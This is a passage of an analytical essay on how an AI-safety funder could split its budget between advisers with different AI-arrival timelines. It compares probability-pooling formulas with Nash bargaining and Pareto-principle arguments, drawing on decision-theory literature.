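Now suppose the fund can afford one of two projects. The first does 1 unit of good if AI arrives in the middle period and nothing otherwise. The second does 0.35 units if AI arrives early or late, and nothing in the middle. Each camp values the first project at 0.19 and the second at 0.81 × 0.35 = 0.28, so both prefer the second. With the logarithmic pool, the first is worth 0.52 and the second 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.17, so the fund would choose the first, even though every adviser prefers the second. Switching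 to the second would be a Pareto improvement, a change that at least one party prefers and none opposes.

The linear pool can't produce this result when the camps share the same values. A project's expected value under the linear pool is the weighted average of the expected values that the camps give it, so if every camp ranks one project above another, the pool does too.

The running example has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose camp A divides its 20% for later arrival into 18% for 2032–2040 and 2% for after 2040 or never, and camp B divides its 90% into 20% and 70%. The logarithmic pool now gives early arrival 48% instead of 40%. If f = s, adding this one line to the questionnaire gives fast work another $8 million. As the forum post's author points out in the comments, asking for more detail about the alternatives can raise the pooled probability of early arrival but never lower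 it, so an adviser who wants more money for fast work has a reason to ask for as many later periods as possible.

One could instead pool the odds that AI has arrived by the end of each period, then subtract successive pooled probabilities to get the probability for each period. This makes the three-period case worse. The pooled probability is 17% by the end of the early period and 83% by the end of the middle one, which leaves 67% for the middle period.

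Dietrich and List describe a theorem that explains why the linear pool gives consistent answers however the outcomes are grouped. With three or more outcomes, linear pools are the only formulas that meet two conditions: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the advisers' probabilities for that event, and advisers who agree on everything get their own forecast back. These pools include the degenerate case in which one adviser gets all the weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can both have this consistency and be externally Bayesian. It also reports that the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek objected to both tests because a pooled distribution is nobody's actual belief and so need not behave like one. That might reassure a journalist summarizing a survey, but a funder has to act on the pooled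 distribution as though it were somebody's belief.

The 52% makes sense in one situation, which Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate in *Geometric Pooling* with two people who start with the same probabilities for two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads and the other sees the second land tails. Their combined evidence leaves only one possible sequence, heads then tails. The logarithmic pool gives that sequence 100%, while the linear pool gives it a third.

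The two extreme camps could be in a similar position. Suppose both began with the linear pool's figures of 40.5%, 19% and 40.5%, and then one found strong evidence against late arrival while the other found separate, equally strong evidence against early arrival. Someone who had seen both sets of evidence would give the middle period 83%. Both camps would be wrong about the two projects because each had seen only half the evidence. Even the logarithmic pool would put too little probability on the middle period.

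### Pooling whole timelines

Because a timeline is a curve, a funder can average two of them either by averaging the probabilities for each year, which is the linear pool, or by averaging the dates at each percentile. With medians of 2030 and 2045, the second method gives a median of 2037, the kind of compromise that Christensen warned against in the restaurant example.

Suppose both advisers have bell-shaped timelines, one centered on 2030 and the other on 2045. The table shows the chance of arrival between 2035 and 2040, first for confident advisers (standard deviation of 3 years) and then for less confident ones (10 years).

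| | Confident advisers | Less confident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Each adviser alone | 5% | 15% |
| Averaging the probabilities for each year | 5% | 15% |
| Averaging the dates at each percentile | 60% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool of the bell curves | 60% | 20% |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer here as averaging the dates. *LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends the logarithmic pool and cites the related advantage that it always preserves log-concavity, a mathematical condition that implies a single peak. With the confident advisers, that peak falls in years when neither expects AI to arrive, while the linear pool keeps both peaks. If advisers follow Ord and hold broad timelines, the choice of pool matters much less.

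Averaging dates also lets a few extreme answers distort the result. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 784,000. An adviser who thinks transformative AI might never come has no date to average for the higher percentiles.

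Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 survey, which asked about full automation in two ways, once in terms of tasks and once in terms of occupations. Earlier analyses averaged the probabilities for each year and found a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski argues that these are two versions of one question. Combining the answers with equal weight gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

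The headline date moved by 26 years mainly because Adamczewski included the answers about occupations. When Adamczewski analyzed each question separately, the median years were close to the old ones. The earlier date had become better known than the evidence justified. Of seven papers that cited at least one of the two results, six cited only the one for tasks. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, so none of these dates is a good current forecast. But a funder could easily make the same mistake by asking its advisers only one version of a question.

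Adamczewski also replaced the mean with the median. The logarithmic pool was impractical because many respondents' curves reached 0% or 100%. At least a quarter of respondents had full automation at 100% by 2103, which a commenter on Grilo (2025), *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, took as a sign that those respondents weren't really experts. Replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones gets around the problem, but the result then depends heavily on the cutoff. When every answer below 10% was raised to 10% and every answer above 90% was lowered to 90%, the logarithmic pool was close to the linear one.

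The median conveniently gives the same curve in both directions. It also made the pooled forecast look more confident than the mean did, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that it was an improvement. It would be a poor choice for a fund whose advisers are split into two camps. If 11 advisers say 80% and 10 say 10%, the median is 80%, but it drops to 10% if two people leave the larger camp. The survey's answers about occupations were similarly split, with one large group of respondents giving probabilities near 0% for 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near 100%.

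### Which disagreement calls for which pool

Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool when advisers have the same information and interpret it differently. When each adviser has private information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. For two camps that started from the same odds, the multiplicative pool is

pooled odds = camp A's odds × camp B's odds / starting odds

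Dividing by the starting odds keeps the fund from counting them twice. If both camps began at 50%, the pooled odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, or 31%. If both began at 20%, the starting odds were 1/4 and the pooled odds are 16/9, or 64%. In the second case, camp A has moved much further from the starting point than camp B, so it must have the stronger evidence. A funder that knows only the current 80% and 10% can't use this formula. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that repeating the formula is dangerous. If advisers adopt the pooled figure and the fund pools again next year, the fund will count the old evidence twice. The logarithmic pool avoids this but understates the combined evidence.

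| Why the camps disagree | Suitable formula | Chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One has the right model, and nobody knows which | Linear pool, with weights that change as predictions succeed or fail | 45% |
| They read the same evidence differently, and each reading is partly right | Logarithmic pool | 40% |
| They have separate evidence and both started at 50% | Multiplicative pool | 31% |
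| They have separate evidence and both started at 20% | Multiplicative pool | 64% |

The cases in the first two rows are hard to tell apart in practice, because camps with rival models have usually read the same reports. A funder can ask each camp how it would explain being wrong. If camp B would say its whole picture of AI progress had been mistaken, the camps hold rival models. If it would say it had given the right considerations slightly too little weight, the logarithmic pool fits better.

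Much of the dispute about AI timelines looks like the first kind, since each side has its own picture of what happens once AI has automated AI research. Averaging the evidence for the two pictures doesn't produce a third that anyone has reason to believe. The linear pool therefore seems the better default for our fund, even though a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that averaging log-odds has done better on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. The case for the linear pool is stronger if the fund plans for three or more periods, because with that pool the advisers can't change the budget by redrawing the periods.

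## The case for bargaining: a budget for each camp

A fund that gives each camp its own $50 million doesn't have to choose a pooling formula. Philosophers developed the theory behind this method for people who are torn between moral theories. It may not suit advisers who share the same values and disagree only about AI timelines.

### From a parliament to a marketplace

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true could imagine a moral parliament, in which each theory the person finds plausible has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates would concede most issues to win the few that matter most to them, so the person might give part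 of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

With an ordinary majority vote, the egoists would have no reason to concede anything. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, therefore have the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. The egoists then face a 10% chance of a decision they hate, and will give something up to avoid it. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know that. Bostrom had already proposed this trick, which works only on imaginary delegates because, as Newberry and Ord admit, real ones would notice.

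Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the voting with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point d, which is what each party gets if negotiations fail. Write u_A(a) for the value that party A puts on an option a. The Nash solution is the option that makes this product as large as possible:

(u_A(a) − u_A(d))^w_A × (u_B(a) − u_B(d))^w_B

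Each bracket is one party's gain from the deal, and the weights w are the credences. With equal weights, the exponents make no difference and the formula multiplies the two gains. It favors even deals because gains of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while gains of 3 and 7 give 21.

Nash proved that, for two parties of equal weight, the Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. First, the result doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures value. Second, no available option is better than the chosen one for one party and at least as good for the other. Third, parties in identical positions do equally well. Fourth, removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the result.

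The formula needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. When the parties are theories in one person's head, there is no fact about what that outcome would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered several candidates, such as a lottery in which the winning theory decides everything, but didn't settle on one. They tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to maximizing expected value across theories, but later softened this to say that it was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

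*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) models its disagreement point on the marketplace. Each theory is treated as owning a share of the person's money in proportion to the person's credence in it, and that share can be spent as the theory recommends. Someone with 60% credence in a theory that favors deworming pills and 40% in one that favors soup kitchens would split their donations 60/40 between the two. Maximizing expected value would instead send everything to deworming if, under each theory, its favored charity were five times as valuable as the other and the two theories' values were on a common scale.

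Departures from proportional shares need the consent of both sides. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor split equally between one theory that favors creating happy people and another that opposes creating anyone. If half the money goes to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out and both theories value the result at zero. Bed nets against malaria are neither theory's favorite, but both approve of them. With f, c and m as the shares of money for fertility, contraception and malaria, the theories' valuations are

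- 10f − 10c + 3m
- −10f + 10c + 3m

The product of the two theories' gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money buys bed nets. Each gain is then 3. Multiplying one theory's valuations by ten would multiply every product by ten, so spending everything on bed nets would still give the largest product. Claiming that more is at stake under one theory therefore doesn't increase its share of the money.

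### From moral theories to dates

Kaczmarek and colleagues give several reasons to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts. The most important is that two moral theories may have no common unit of value, in which case an expected value across them is meaningless. Our fund can calculate an expected value because its camps share the same values and agree about what each project would achieve if AI arrived early or late.

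Lloyd, one of the three authors, also warns in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* against trusting the appeal of proportional shares outside ethics. He describes investors choosing among five funds. If four of the funds hold bonds and one holds stocks, they often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds. If four hold stocks, similar investors often put four-fifths in stocks. This looks like a bias, and a funder that finds it natural to give two camps $50 million each may be making the same mistake.

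Another of Lloyd's arguments partly applies to timelines. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of independent bets, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Decisions based on a moral theory aren't independent, since a theory that is wrong about one is wrong about every similar one. The fund's grants are in much the same position, because they all depend on a single arrival date. But this argument weakens only one defense of maximizing expected value. A funder worried about losing everything on one date could still pool the probabilities and then spread its money more widely.

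Lloyd also points out that people can be morally unsure how much risk to accept. If they handle moral uncertainty with the same rule they use for risk, they have to apply the rule to their uncertainty about the rule itself, and so on without end. Uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't lead to this regress.

The analogy is better when the camps disagree about methods. Suppose members of camp B think nobody can forecast a technology from a few years of benchmark results, and gave 10% only because the funder insisted on a number. Averaging would treat that number as the same kind of estimate as camp A's 80%, which came from a detailed model. But the camps disagree about whether such models deserve any trust, so the funder would settle the dispute by assuming one side's answer.

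Unlike moral theories, the camps are also made up of real people, which solves the problem of the disagreement point because the fund's rules can state what each camp controls if talks fail. If each camp's donors supplied half the money, each camp would have had roughly $50 million without the fund, and it can reasonably refuse any deal that leaves it worse off. But a single donor who pays both camps for advice doesn't owe either of them a share of the budget, and the theory of moral uncertainty gives that donor little reason to bargain over a date.

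### Open Philanthropy's fairness agreements

Open Philanthropy faced a related choice in its 2018 update on how it would divide its capital. It could treat its worldviews as agents with different goals, able to trade and make agreements, or as beliefs, with probabilities it could use to calculate expected values. It didn't commit to either, and expected to end up with something in between.

Expected value alone seemed likely to put nearly all the money behind one worldview. Suppose a grantmaker has 50% credence that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and 50% that it counts for nothing. On average, a chicken then counts for 0.5% as much as a human, so helping 300,000 chickens does more good than helping 1,000 people. Because chickens are so cheap to help, work on farm animals could take priority over all other work aimed at near-term good, even though the grantmaker sees a 50% chance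 that chickens don't matter at all. Open Philanthropy leaned toward separate budgets with separate standards for judging grants.

But Open Philanthropy made an exception for the view that animals deserve no weight because they aren't conscious. Whether animals are conscious is a question of fact, and Open Philanthropy thought expected value was the right way to handle uncertainty about it. By the same reasoning, camps that disagree only about when AI will arrive should pool their probabilities, and separate budgets should be reserved for camps that also differ in values or methods.

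Once budgets are separate, equal shares or shares based on credence are only a starting point. Open Philanthropy also proposed fairness agreements, which are deals that supporters of different worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less. For example, before anyone had studied the risk of civilization's collapse, people focused on the long-term future and people focused on the near term might have agreed that the long-term side would get more money if the risk turned out to be high and less if it turned out to be low. A funder that now knows roughly how high the risk is can divide its money as this hypothetical deal would have required.

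Our fund could do something similar by asking what the two camps would have agreed to ten years ago, before either knew how many good projects it would find. They might have agreed that a camp with unexpectedly good projects would get $10 million from the other. If camp A has since found far more good projects than it expected and camp B hasn't, the fund would give camp A $60 million today.

Nobody can check the terms of an agreement that was never made. Camp B might reply that it would have asked for a higher threshold or a smaller transfer, and the fund would have no document to consult. Open Philanthropy was quite unsure how to identify these agreements. A new fund can avoid the problem by having its camps write down the terms before they look for projects.

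### Fifty million dollars each

If returns diminish logarithmically and success is worth the same in both worlds, a camp that ignores the other's spending will divide its $50 million in proportion to its own probabilities.

| | Fast work | Slow work |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A | $40 million | $10 million |
| Camp B | $5 million | $45 million |
| Total | $45 million | $55 million |

The total is the same as under the linear pool, because adding up two equal budgets divided in this way averages the camps' probabilities.

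The camps are unlikely to keep this split. Camp A wants the whole fund to spend $20 million on slow work and sees that camp B is already spending $45 million on it, so camp A moves its own $10 million to fast work. Camp B wants only $10 million of fast work in total and sees that camp A is paying for far more, so camp B moves its $5 million to slow work. Each camp now funds only the work for the world it thinks more likely and leaves the rest to the other. The fund is split 50/50, and neither camp can improve on that by changing its own spending.

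After this adjustment, the camps' exact probabilities hardly matter. If new evidence lowered camp A's probability from 80% to 55%, the linear pool would fall from 45% to 32.5%, and a pooling funder would cut fast work by $12.5 million. But camp A would still want $55 million of fast work in total, so it would spend all $50 million of its budget on it. Spending under separate budgets can therefore stay the same despite large changes of opinion, which is a serious defect if those changes reflect good evidence.

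Neither the 45/55 split nor the 50/50 split leaves room for a deal about how much of each kind of work to buy, because as long as fast work gets between $10 million and $80 million, moving a dollar in either direction pleases one camp and displeases the other. The Nash solution is then the disagreement point, meaning the budget that applies if the talks fail, so a different disagreement point gives a different budget.

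| What happens if talks fail | Fast work under the Nash solution |
|---|---|
| A coin toss decides which camp controls the whole $100 million | $42 million |
| Each camp does as badly as it would under the other's favorite plan | $42 million |
| Each camp spends $50 million and ignores the other's spending | $45 million |
| Each camp spends $50 million and reacts to the other's spending | $50 million |

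The fund's rule for failed talks can therefore move $8 million, more than the choice between the linear and logarithmic pools.

Separate budgets also limit the influence of extreme claims. Suppose camp A claims that success in an early world is worth 100 times as much as success in a late one, while camp B still thinks they are worth the same. If the fund uses the linear pool and both camps put the same value on success in a late world, it will spend $99 million on fast work. With separate budgets, camp A can't spend more than its own $50 million. This protects the fund if camp A is exaggerating, but would badly underfund fast work if camp A were right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about moral theories with tiny credences and enormous stakes. They find the Nash approach somewhat better than expected value at keeping such theories from dominating decisions, but aren't sure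 that this is an advantage.

### Compromises and trades

Now suppose returns are constant. A dollar of fast work does 1 unit of good if AI comes early, and a dollar of slow work does 1 unit if it comes late. A third project, perhaps a legal defense fund for whistleblowers at AI companies, does 0.7 units per dollar whether AI comes early or late.

Each camp values a dollar in the defense fund at 0.7, but camp A values a dollar of fast work at 0.8 and camp B values a dollar of slow work at 0.9. So if they act separately, camp A spends its $50 million on fast work and camp B spends its $50 million on slow work. Camp A values the combined result at 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50, and camp B values it at 50 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9 = 50. If they instead put the whole $100 million into the defense fund, each would value the result at 70. Both camps therefore prefer this compromise to acting separately.

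Each camp still has a reason to break the deal.

| | Camp B pays for the defense fund | Camp B pays for slow work |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A pays for the defense fund | A: 70, B: 70 | A: 45, B: 80 |
| Camp A pays for fast work | A: 75, B: 40 | A: 50, B: 50 |

Whatever the other camp does, camp A does 5 better by buying fast work and camp B does 10 better by buying slow work. If both act on this, they end up at 50 each. Separate foundations would need a contract or a good deal of trust to avoid this outcome, but one fund that holds all the money can avoid it by releasing the money only as a single $100 million grant that both camps have approved.

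A pooling funder never faces the temptation, because it picks the defense fund directly under either formula, without negotiation. Under the linear pool, a dollar is worth 0.45 on fast work, 0.55 on slow work and 0.7 in the defense fund. Under the logarithmic pool, the values are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.7.

The Nash solution gives the same answer. Each camp gains 20 over what it would get from separate budgets, and the product of those gains, 400, is the highest available. The example follows one by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in which each of two theories gets 1 from its favorite option, nothing from the other's favorite and 0.7 from a third option. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, the Nash solution is the third option for any credence between 30% and 70%.

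If each camp thought the other's favorite project was useless, a joint project would be a worthwhile compromise only if each camp thought it did at least half as much good per dollar as its own favorite. In our fund, each camp gives the other's work some chance of being useful, so the threshold is a little higher. Camp A would accept any joint project it valued at more than 0.5 per dollar, the average of 0.8 for its own favorite and 0.2 for camp B's, and camp B's threshold is the same. Timeline camps probably have many such projects to choose from, since they share the same goals and much of what helps in 2030 would also help in 2040.

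The camps can also trade, with each giving way on a decision that matters less to it. Suppose the fund has to choose between an emergency legal team and a training program for civil servants, and also between a short fellowship and a research institute. The table shows how many units of good each option would do in the world it suits, and how many each camp expects from it. No option does any good in the other world.

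| | Good done if useful | Camp A's estimate | Camp B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency legal team (early) | 9 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Training program (late) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Short fellowship (early) | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Research institute (late) | 6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

Camp A prefers the early option in both decisions and camp B prefers the late one. If they toss a coin for each decision, camp A expects 5.2 in total and camp B about 4.2. But camp A cares much more about the legal team and camp B much more about the institute. If camp A decides on the legal team and camp B decides on the institute, camp A expects 8.4 and camp B 6.3.

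They will find this trade only if they negotiate both decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a major weakness of bargaining, because the result depends on how someone happens to divide up the decisions. Bundling every decision a person will ever make would solve the problem in theory, but nobody could do it. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bundle as many decisions as they can make at one time. For a fund, this would mean negotiating a year's grants as a package instead of one by one.

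Trades can also stop the camps from disrupting each other's work. Suppose camp A hires senior researchers for urgent one-year projects, and those researchers supervise PhD students funded by camp B. The students then lose their supervisors. Camp A could agree to hire elsewhere if camp B lets the supervisors spend a day a week on camp A's projects. The camps can also bet on when advanced AI will arrive or lend each other money.

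Some decisions can't be divided or traded. A fund can support only one version of a bill, for example. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each party a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to its share, and letting the parties negotiate before the draw. In their example, a rescuer is torn between two moral theories that disagree about how much a canary's life is worth compared with a giraffe's. Ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft of a flooding mine and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 60% of each kind. The lottery would be a coin toss between the shafts, which would save half of each kind on average. Both theories therefore prefer to block neither shaft, and they can agree on that without a draw.

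If no such deal exists, somebody has to use the lottery or break the tie. The authors disagree about whether a lottery is acceptable in serious cases. With constant returns, the Nash approach also ranks giving each camp $50 million and tossing a coin for the whole $100 million equally, since each camp values both at 50. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a budget would be equally happy with the coin toss. If the camps would refuse the toss, they want something that these calculations leave out, perhaps a guarantee that some of their own projects will go ahead.

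### Whether the better negotiator wins

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects to separate budgets on two grounds. Fixed budgets waste money when the supply of good projects changes from year to year, because both sides could do better by moving money to whichever has the better projects at the time. Letting the sides trade would fix this, but Sempere thinks the prices they agree on would be "dangling", meaning they would depend on each side's negotiating position, skill and stubbornness instead of on how much good the projects do.

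The whistleblower example shows how much the budget could depend on bargaining skill rather than on anything about AI timelines. Both camps prefer spending everything on the defense fund to having separate budgets, but would also accept many other deals. A stubborn camp A could demand $33 million of fast work, with the rest going to the defense fund. Camp B would then be no worse off than with separate budgets, so it might give in. A stubborn camp B could demand $40 million of slow work on the same terms.

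The best reply is that the funder can ask each camp for its estimates, apply the Nash formula itself and announce the result. The camps don't have to haggle, so a camp gains nothing by being stubborn. In this example, the defense fund gets the full $100 million.

A camp could still lie about its estimates. Lying about the date wouldn't help in this case, because the defense fund would win even if camp A claimed 100% and camp B claimed 0%. But if camp B falsely claimed that the defense fund did only 0.55 units of good per dollar, the formula would move $13 million into slow work. The funder can guard against this by getting an independent opinion of each project, which is much easier than getting one on when AI will arrive.

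This reply answers the complaint about skill but not the one about position, since the result still depends on the disagreement point. If camp A had a larger budget, it would get more of what it wants, even if its forecast were no better. Pooling has a similar weakness, because the weights also depend on somebody's judgment, and a persuasive adviser can end up with more weight than they deserve. But a pooling funder can at least justify a weight by pointing to a camp's forecasting record. A bargaining funder has to justify each camp's budget as a fair share of the money, which is easy if the camps' donors contributed it and hard if they didn't.

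Sempere would rather have funders estimate directly how much good different projects do and move money until the last dollar given to each does the same amount of good. For the large foundations Sempere had in mind, that means comparing benefits to chickens, children and future generations, and Sempere concedes that the estimates for speculative long-term work are still very rudimentary. Our fund's task is much easier because its camps already agree about what each project would achieve in each world, so it only has to estimate the probability of early arrival. Sempere's objection is therefore strongest when the camps disagree only about dates.

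## When bargaining and pooling recommend the same spending

If two camps want the same outcomes and disagree only about AI timelines, every efficient deal between them leads to the same spending as a linear pool with some set of weights. A deal is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is available. The spending that bargaining and pooling recommend differs much more when the camps also have different values.

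### The proof

Let V_early(x) be the good that a spending plan x does if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, and V_late(x) the good it does otherwise. The camps share the same values and agree about what each project would achieve, so these two numbers are the same for both. Camp A's expected value for the plan is

U_A(x) = p_A × V_early(x) + (1 − p_A) × V_late(x)

and camp B's is the same with p_B in place of p_A. Now add the two with weights that sum to one, and collect terms:

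w_A × U_A(x) + w_B × U_B(x) = p × V_early(x) + (1 − p) × V_late(x)

where p = w_A × p_A + w_B × p_B

This p is the linear pool, so a funder who pools with the same weights would choose the plan with the highest weighted sum of the camps' expected values.

An efficient deal always maximizes some weighted sum of the two camps' expected values. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves this for an agent that acts on behalf of two parties with different beliefs. We can plot each plan as a point, with camp A's expected value on one axis and camp B's on the other. If the fund can also choose between plans by lottery, the points fill a shape with no dents. An efficient plan lies on the shape's outer edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Conversely, a plan that maximizes a weighted sum is efficient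 if both weights are positive, because any Pareto improvement would raise the sum.

In the running example with logarithmic returns and f = s, every efficient deal spends between $10 million and $80 million on fast work, and each amount corresponds to one weight for camp A.

| How the camps reach a deal | Fast work | Camp A's weight in the matching linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution, with a coin toss for the whole budget if talks fail | $42 million | 46% |
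| Nash solution, with separate budgets that ignore each other if talks fail | $45 million | 50% |
| Nash solution, with separate budgets that react to each other if talks fail | $50 million | 57% |

The remaining dispute is whether the weights should reflect forecasting records or what each camp could get without a deal. With equal exponents, the Nash formula gives each camp an implied weight inversely proportional to its gain from the deal, regardless of forecasting records. Camp A gains somewhat more than camp B by avoiding the coin toss, so its weight is slightly less than half.

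The harm can be small or large. If the camps deserve equal weight, the $50 million deal does only as much harm as a $500,000 budget cut. But if the fund's rules gave camp A the whole $100 million whenever talks failed, camp A would hold out for $80 million of fast work, which would do as much harm as a $26 million cut.

### Where the result stops

Bargaining and pooling recommend the same spending only if the deal is efficient. If two camps each spend $50 million on their own favorite work when both would prefer the legal defense fund for whistleblowers, no linear pool would recommend that split. A linear pool would choose the defense fund with any weight for camp A between 29% and 86%, so a funder here can be very unsure about the weights and still make the right choice.

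The proof also requires the camps to agree about what each project would do in each world. If they don't, the fund can sometimes repair the proof by dividing the worlds into more specific cases. For example, if the camps disagree about whether an emergency legal team could find staff in time, the fund can split early arrival into "early, with a full team" and "early, without one" and pool the probabilities of each. Critch and Russell also assume that each camp knows what the other believes and no longer wants to change its mind. Over several years, the weights in an efficient deal can shift as evidence arrives.

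The result doesn't cover the logarithmic pool, which doesn't add up the camps' expected values with fixed weights. With only two periods, its 40% still lies between the camps' numbers, so spending $40 million on fast work is efficient and matches a linear pool that gives camp A 43% of the weight. But the matching weight changes with the camps' opinions. If camp B moved from 10% to 1%, a logarithmic pool with equal weights would match a linear pool that gave camp A only 20%. With three periods, there may be no matching linear pool, since the logarithmic pool can recommend a project that every camp likes less than the same alternative.

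The proof also assumes that the camps report their true probabilities. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies what happens when advisers can exaggerate, in a model with the same logarithmic returns and linear pool as our fund. Camp A wants the fund to spend $80 million on fast work and expects averaging to produce far less, so it reports 100%. Camp B reports 0%. The pooled figure is 50%, and the fund splits its money evenly. With two advisers and two outcomes, the pooled figure is always the median of 50% and the advisers' two true probabilities.

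The camps reach the same split when each has $50 million and reacts to the other's spending, because reporting a probability to an equally weighted pool amounts to choosing how to divide half the budget. A funder that pools dishonest reports therefore unintentionally sets up separate budgets.

With two periods, the outcome is still efficient, but with three it may not be. Chambers and colleagues give an example that fits timelines well. One camp thinks AI is equally likely to come in the early or middle period and rules out the late one. The other thinks the middle and late periods are equally likely and rules out the early one. If both camps report honestly, half the money goes to work for the middle period and a quarter to each of the others. If they report strategically, each leaves part of the middle period for the other to fund, and every period gets a third. Both camps consider this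 worse than the honest split, by about as much as a 6% budget cut.

### When the camps want different things

The Pareto principle in economics is the rule that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. The rule causes problems whenever members differ in both beliefs and values.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group can form one set of probabilities and one set of values and then maximize expected value, as a rational individual would. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. If all members held the same probabilities, the group had to adopt them. The group also could never pass up a Pareto improvement. They proved that only dictatorial ways of combining beliefs meet all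 these conditions, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's.

A grant that matters to only one camp shows the difficulty. Suppose that, by camp A's values, the grant does 1 unit of good if AI comes early and 2 units of harm if it comes late, while camp B doesn't care either way. Camp A puts the chance of early AI at 80%, so it expects 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 and wants the grant. A fund that uses the pooled 45% expects 0.45 − 1.10 = −0.65 and turns it down, though one camp wants it and the other has no objection. The fund would have to use 80% to avoid ever doing this to camp A, and 10% to avoid ever doing it to camp B. It can't use both, so it can satisfy the Pareto principle only by adopting one camp's beliefs and values and giving the other camp's values no weight.

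Even that doesn't satisfy a stronger version of the principle, under which the group must adopt any member's preference that no other member opposes. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, reports that this version leads to a contradiction. Camps with identical values avoid the problem entirely because no grant matters to only one of them.

### Approval for opposite reasons

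The usual response is to question the Pareto principle. Suppose a grant would found an advocacy group. If AI comes early, the group will push hospitals to adopt it fast, which camp A wants but camp B considers reckless. If AI comes late, the group will have time to win strict licensing laws, which camp B wants but camp A considers harmful. This example raises camp A's probability of early arrival from 80% to 90% to keep the arithmetic symmetrical.

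| | AI comes early | AI comes late | The camp's own expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | +1 | −3 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 |
| Camp B | −3 | +1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Both camps approve, so they would fund the group if they bargained. A funder that pools the probabilities and adds up the values would refuse, whatever probability it arrived at, because the total is −2 on any date. This total treats a unit for camp A as equal to a unit for camp B, but it would still be negative in both cases even if camp A's units counted double.

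Mongin calls this kind of agreement, in which people support the same action for contradictory reasons, spurious unanimity. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some want it because they expect an influx of foreign goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. Others want it because they expect a little extra convenience that will leave a way of life they value intact. Mongin argues that an international agency shouldn't base its case for the bridge on this agreement. The agreement isn't a reason to refuse the bridge either, so the agency has to judge it by other means.

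Such cases aren't rare. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, there are infinitely many of them whenever two people hold different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all favor a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with it. The same could easily happen at a fund, where two timeline camps might both welcome a new board with the power to settle their disputes because each expects the board to take its side.

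A defender of bargaining could reply that each camp knows the other's forecast and consents anyway. That reply seems good if the camps are risking their own donors' money. It is much weaker for a single funder that wants good results by both camps' standards, because the funder knows that one camp will lose three times what the other gains.

### How much of the Pareto principle to keep

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) restrict the Pareto principle to options for which all members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities and its values are a linear combination of their values. The theorem allows negative weights,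 and ruling them out requires further conditions.

A condition about agreed probabilities can also settle the disputed ones. The proof starts from an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% probability. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided into ever smaller ones, which guarantees enough events of this kind to work out the group's probability for every other event.

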